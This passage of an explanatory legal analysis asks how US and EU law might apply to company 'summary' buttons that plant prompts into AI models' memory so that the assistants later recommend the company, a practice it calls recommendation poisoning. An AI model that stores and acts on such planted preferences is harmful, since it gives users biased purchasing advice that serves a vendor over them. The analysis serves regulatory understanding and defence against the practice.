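Competitors may also be able to sue under the federal Lanham Act, which covers false or misleading descriptions of products in commercial advertising. A specific claim that Norvale makes the fewest errors would be easier to challenge than "go-to source", which a court might dismiss as ordinary sales talk. People know to discount such talk from the company itself, but they might not when an assistant repeats it.

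### How EU rules might apply

The EU's main law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers. Article 7 prohibits omitting or hiding important information if this is likely to make an average consumer make a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Failing to make clear a practice's commercial purpose can also break the rule, unless that purpose is obvious from the context.

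Readers know that Norvale's blog belongs to a business, but they might not realise that a summary button is also an attempt to influence later purchases. The difficulty would again be linking the button to a consumer's decision. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted such decisions broadly, to include entering a shop as well as buying something. Following an assistant's recommendation to Norvale's website might therefore count, but a regulator would still need evidence that the button was likely to lead readers there.

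The directive's list of practices that are always unfair is less helpful. It bans undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content, and search results that don't disclose payment for advertising or a higher ranking. Norvale hasn't paid a publisher or the assistant's developer, so neither ban fits well.

The directive wouldn't protect the finance chief who chose Relecloud, because the purchase was for a company. A separate directive on misleading and comparative advertising covers businesses. It applies to advertising that deceives the people it reaches and is likely to affect their economic behaviour or harm a competitor.

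Other EU rules sound relevant but have important limits:

- The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interface designs on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. A company's own blog normally isn't one.
- The AI Act bans certain uses of AI with manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when they seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A biased software recommendation would rarely reach that level.
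- The ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a website stores information on a user's device, which is why sites ask about cookies. ChatGPT and Claude keep memories on their companies' servers, so the rule is a poor fit. It might be more relevant to an agent such as OpenClaw, which keeps its memory file on the user's own computer.

A European website may need permission to store a tracking cookie in a visitor's browser, but no equally specific rule covers asking the visitor's assistant to store a preference.

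### No known enforcement

As of early December 2026, no US or EU regulator appears to have brought a case or issued guidance about these buttons, and no formal complaint appears to be public. How the general rules apply to them is therefore untested.

The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, is the closest thing to an official record. It classifies the practice as an incident that has already caused harm, because Microsoft observed real attempts, but those attempts do not show that anyone received worse advice. The entry also attributes the prompts to over 50 companies, when the correct number is 31. AI generated the text, and a notice on the page warns against presenting it as the OECD's official view.
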